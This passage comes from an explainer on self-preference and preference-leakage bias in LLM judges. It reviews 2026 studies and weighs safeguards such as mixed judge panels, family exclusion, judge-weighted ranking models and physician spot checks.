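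Newer judges vary more in how they treat their own makers' models. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges mark 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons that already had human votes. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favoured their own makers' models more than the voters did. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked Anthropic's models down, and GPT-6 Luna favoured Anthropic's models but not OpenAI's. In *UXBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 also underrated Claude models, while GPT-5.2 strongly favoured GPT models. Evaluators therefore have to measure a judge's bias because they can't predict it from the judge's maker.

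### Models trained on the judge's own writing

A judge may also favour a model from another company if that model was trained on the judge's answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged these copies against one another.

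The preference leakage score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. If GPT-4o gives its student 60% of the wins against Gemini's student, and Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%, the average is 50% and GPT-4o's excess is 10/50 = 20%. The final score averages this with Gemini's excess for its own student.

For the Mistral students, the score was 23.6% with GPT-4o and Gemini as judges, 16.4% with Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% with GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students showed the same pattern. Every large score involved Gemini, so the effect isn't universal. GPT-4o and Llama may judge answers similarly.

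In further tests with GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judge was a close relative of the model that wrote the training answers, and to 2.8% when it was a more distant relative. The score also rose with the share of training text that came from the judge, and no level was clearly safe. The judges could not reliably recognise the work of models trained on their answers, so the effect doesn't seem to require recognition. Rewriting the answers to remove their style or formatting roughly halved the score for GPT-4o and Gemini.

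A similar problem can arise when developers use a judge's marks as rewards in training. Another 2026 paper titled *Judging the Judges* trained models this way and tested them on HealthBench, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The model trained on GPT-4o's marks scored 33.5%, and the one trained on Qwen's marks scored 31.0%. When GLM-5.3-Flash marked the same answers, the order reversed, with the GPT-4o-trained model at 28.5% and the Qwen-trained model at 29.0%.

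### What the safeguards fix and what they leave

The simplest safeguard is to bar judges from marking models in their own family, as Auto-Arena does. This prevents direct self-preference and family preference, but not GPT-6 Luna's preference for Anthropic's models. It also doesn't address contestants that learned from a judge's answers, and such training is hard to detect because most developers don't disclose their training data. In Han and Kim's data, the rule would have removed between 31% and 63% of the comparisons, depending on the judge.

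In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) advise using a judge from another model family to compare vendors, but acknowledge that they didn't do so in their own chatbot test. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, allows the judge and a contestant to come from the same company, but then also reports that contestant's rank under a second judge. Readers can then see whether the rank depends on the judge, though not which judge is right.

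Mixed panels reduce the effect of each judge's preferences. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 alone was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, while a five-family panel was 4.2 times as likely to pass GPT-5's failures. The remaining bias may come from mistakes that the judges share. Han and Kim's results also show how much the choice of judges matters. Of the 36 possible pairs of the nine contestants, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each disagreed with the human voters on the order of two, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on six each, and GPT-6 Luna on 15. A majority vote of all five disagreed with the voters on four pairs, which was better than the worst judge but not as good as the best two.

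*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used the lower of two judges' scores so that neither could inflate a result. This gives the stricter judge more influence, and a judge could still lower a rival's score. The study found no consistent preference in either judge for models from its own family.

Another approach is to estimate each judge's habits and adjust for them. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, give every judge a weight, *γ*, for how sharply it distinguishes good contestants from bad ones:

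P(judge prefers A to B) = logistic(*γ* × (quality of A − quality of B))

The method estimates the judges' weights and the contestants' quality together, without human labels. If A is one unit better than B, a judge with a weight of 3.5 prefers A 97% of the time, while a judge with a weight of 0.05 prefers A only slightly more than half the time and hardly affects the ranking. On early Chatbot Arena data, this method raised the Spearman correlation with the human ranking from 0.970 to 0.996. For 20 models, that is a drop in the sum of squared rank differences from 40 to about 6.

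The method removes noise better than it removes bias. The formula has no term for a judge's own family, and it measures sharpness against a ranking that the judges produced. If most judges share a preference, those that show it most consistently may get the highest weights. The *Play Favorites* model estimates family preference so that an evaluator can subtract it, but the model needs independent ratings. Li and colleagues' most successful correction also used separate examples. It reduced their measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3, whereas extra instructions in the prompt did not help.

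Human spot checks provide independent evidence about a judge's scores, but they can reveal favouritism towards the judge's own family only if they include answers from that family. In *MedRealMM* (2026), judges from three companies gave average scores within 3% of one another and agreed well with physicians. All the answers in that check came from Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the judges, so the check could not have revealed such favouritism. Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend sampling answers separately from inside and outside the judge's family.

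The samples also have to be large, because experts disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports a disagreement rate of about 22.5%. In *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians' scores for the same answer differed by an average of 23.5 points out of 100 across 78 cases. If a judge's scores differ from a physician's by a similar amount, and the differences are roughly normally distributed, the average difference over 78 answers has a standard error of about 3.3 points. A check of that size could easily miss a bias of 4.6 points, the amount by which GPT-5 raised its own score.
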